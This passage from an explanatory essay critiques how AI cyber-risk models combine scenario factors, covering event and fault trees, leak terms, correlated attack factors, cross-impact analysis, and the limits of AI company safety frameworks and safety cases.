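### Combinations inside a scenario

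After choosing a scenario, a modeller has to work out which combinations of steps lead to harm. The review by Touzet and colleagues that accompanies the two papers by Murray's team examined five safety-critical fields and recommended an approach based on probabilistic risk assessment and causal trees. A fault tree, like the one for the car that fails to start, works back from an unwanted outcome to its causes. An event tree starts with a triggering event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works. With three safeguards, the tree has 2³ = 8 possible paths.

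A tree therefore combines factors systematically, but only for the outcome or trigger at its root. Someone has to choose the roots first, and a morphological box can help with that. A team that uses only trees may analyse each scenario thoroughly but leave out others.

Trees can also omit routes. Suppose an attacker can get into a network in two independent ways, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Modellers normally add a "leak" term for routes they haven't thought of, and a leak of 0.1 would raise the total to about 0.50. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they haven't included every route. Everett and Dezfuli warned about the same mistake on a larger scale. The error compounds because an attack needs several steps to succeed. If unlisted routes account for a tenth of the chance of success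 at each of five steps, the estimate for the whole attack will be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of what it should be.

The team limits this error by keeping a step whole when experts can judge it better that way. An expert who estimates how often a state gets into a network can draw on every case they know, but one who estimates two particular methods may overlook the others. Splitting a step therefore doesn't always make the model more complete.

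The factors within a scenario can also influence each other. Murray and colleagues point out that more people will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed, but they don't measure this relationship. Suppose there are either 100 or 300 attempts, and the probability that each succeeds is either 0.1 or 0.3, with both values of each equally likely. If the two quantities are independent, the average number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.2 = 40. If they rise together, it is (10 + 90)/2 = 50, a quarter more.

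### What AI companies use

Cross-impact analysis is designed to capture relationships like these. Koessler and Schuett proposed it to AI companies in 2023 as a technique for analysing risks that a company has already identified, not as a replacement for brainstorming. It would suit the nine cyber scenarios because some of them feed into others. For example, in one scenario criminals break into networks using stolen credentials, and the extortion scenarios also begin with a break-in. An expert could judge all 72 directed influences among the nine scenarios in an afternoon.

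According to Murray and colleagues, leading AI companies in 2025 used safety frameworks in which they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, attached safeguards to each threshold and tested whether a model had reached one. This procedure does not require them to combine factors. Wisakanto and colleagues criticize these frameworks for focusing on a narrow set of threats and overlooking interactions between capabilities and between AI systems.

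Neither account describes a company using a morphological box or a cross-impact matrix. This is weak evidence that none does, since both groups were arguing for an alternative and companies may combine factors in unpublished threat modelling. A threshold for one capability can also come from a detailed scenario that a company had already worked out, but outsiders couldn't check the combinations in it.

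These methods may be most likely to enter company practice through safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Murray and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to include safety cases in their research and governance. They suggest that risk models could support a safety case's claim that "all key hazards have been identified and estimated", and describe their method as designed to map every possible scenario. They also say that the space of risks is too large to model in full. A set of nine scenarios, chosen partly because they are familiar, can't support a claim about all key hazards.

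A company could make a more modest claim if it published the full table of combinations with a reason for each one it dropped. The cyber report lists the rules and the nine combinations that remained, but doesn't show which rule removed which combination. An outsider therefore can't lift a single exclusion and see which combinations return, as a reader of the Norwegian defence study can.

The company would also have to estimate how much of the total risk its chosen scenarios represent, which requires a judgement about the combinations that nobody modelled. Murray and colleagues include this step in their proposal for setting limits on risk. For example, if a regulator tolerates $1 billion of expected harm a year and the modelled scenarios account for a quarter of the total, their combined expected harm has to stay below $250 million. If they account for a tenth, the limit falls to $100 million.
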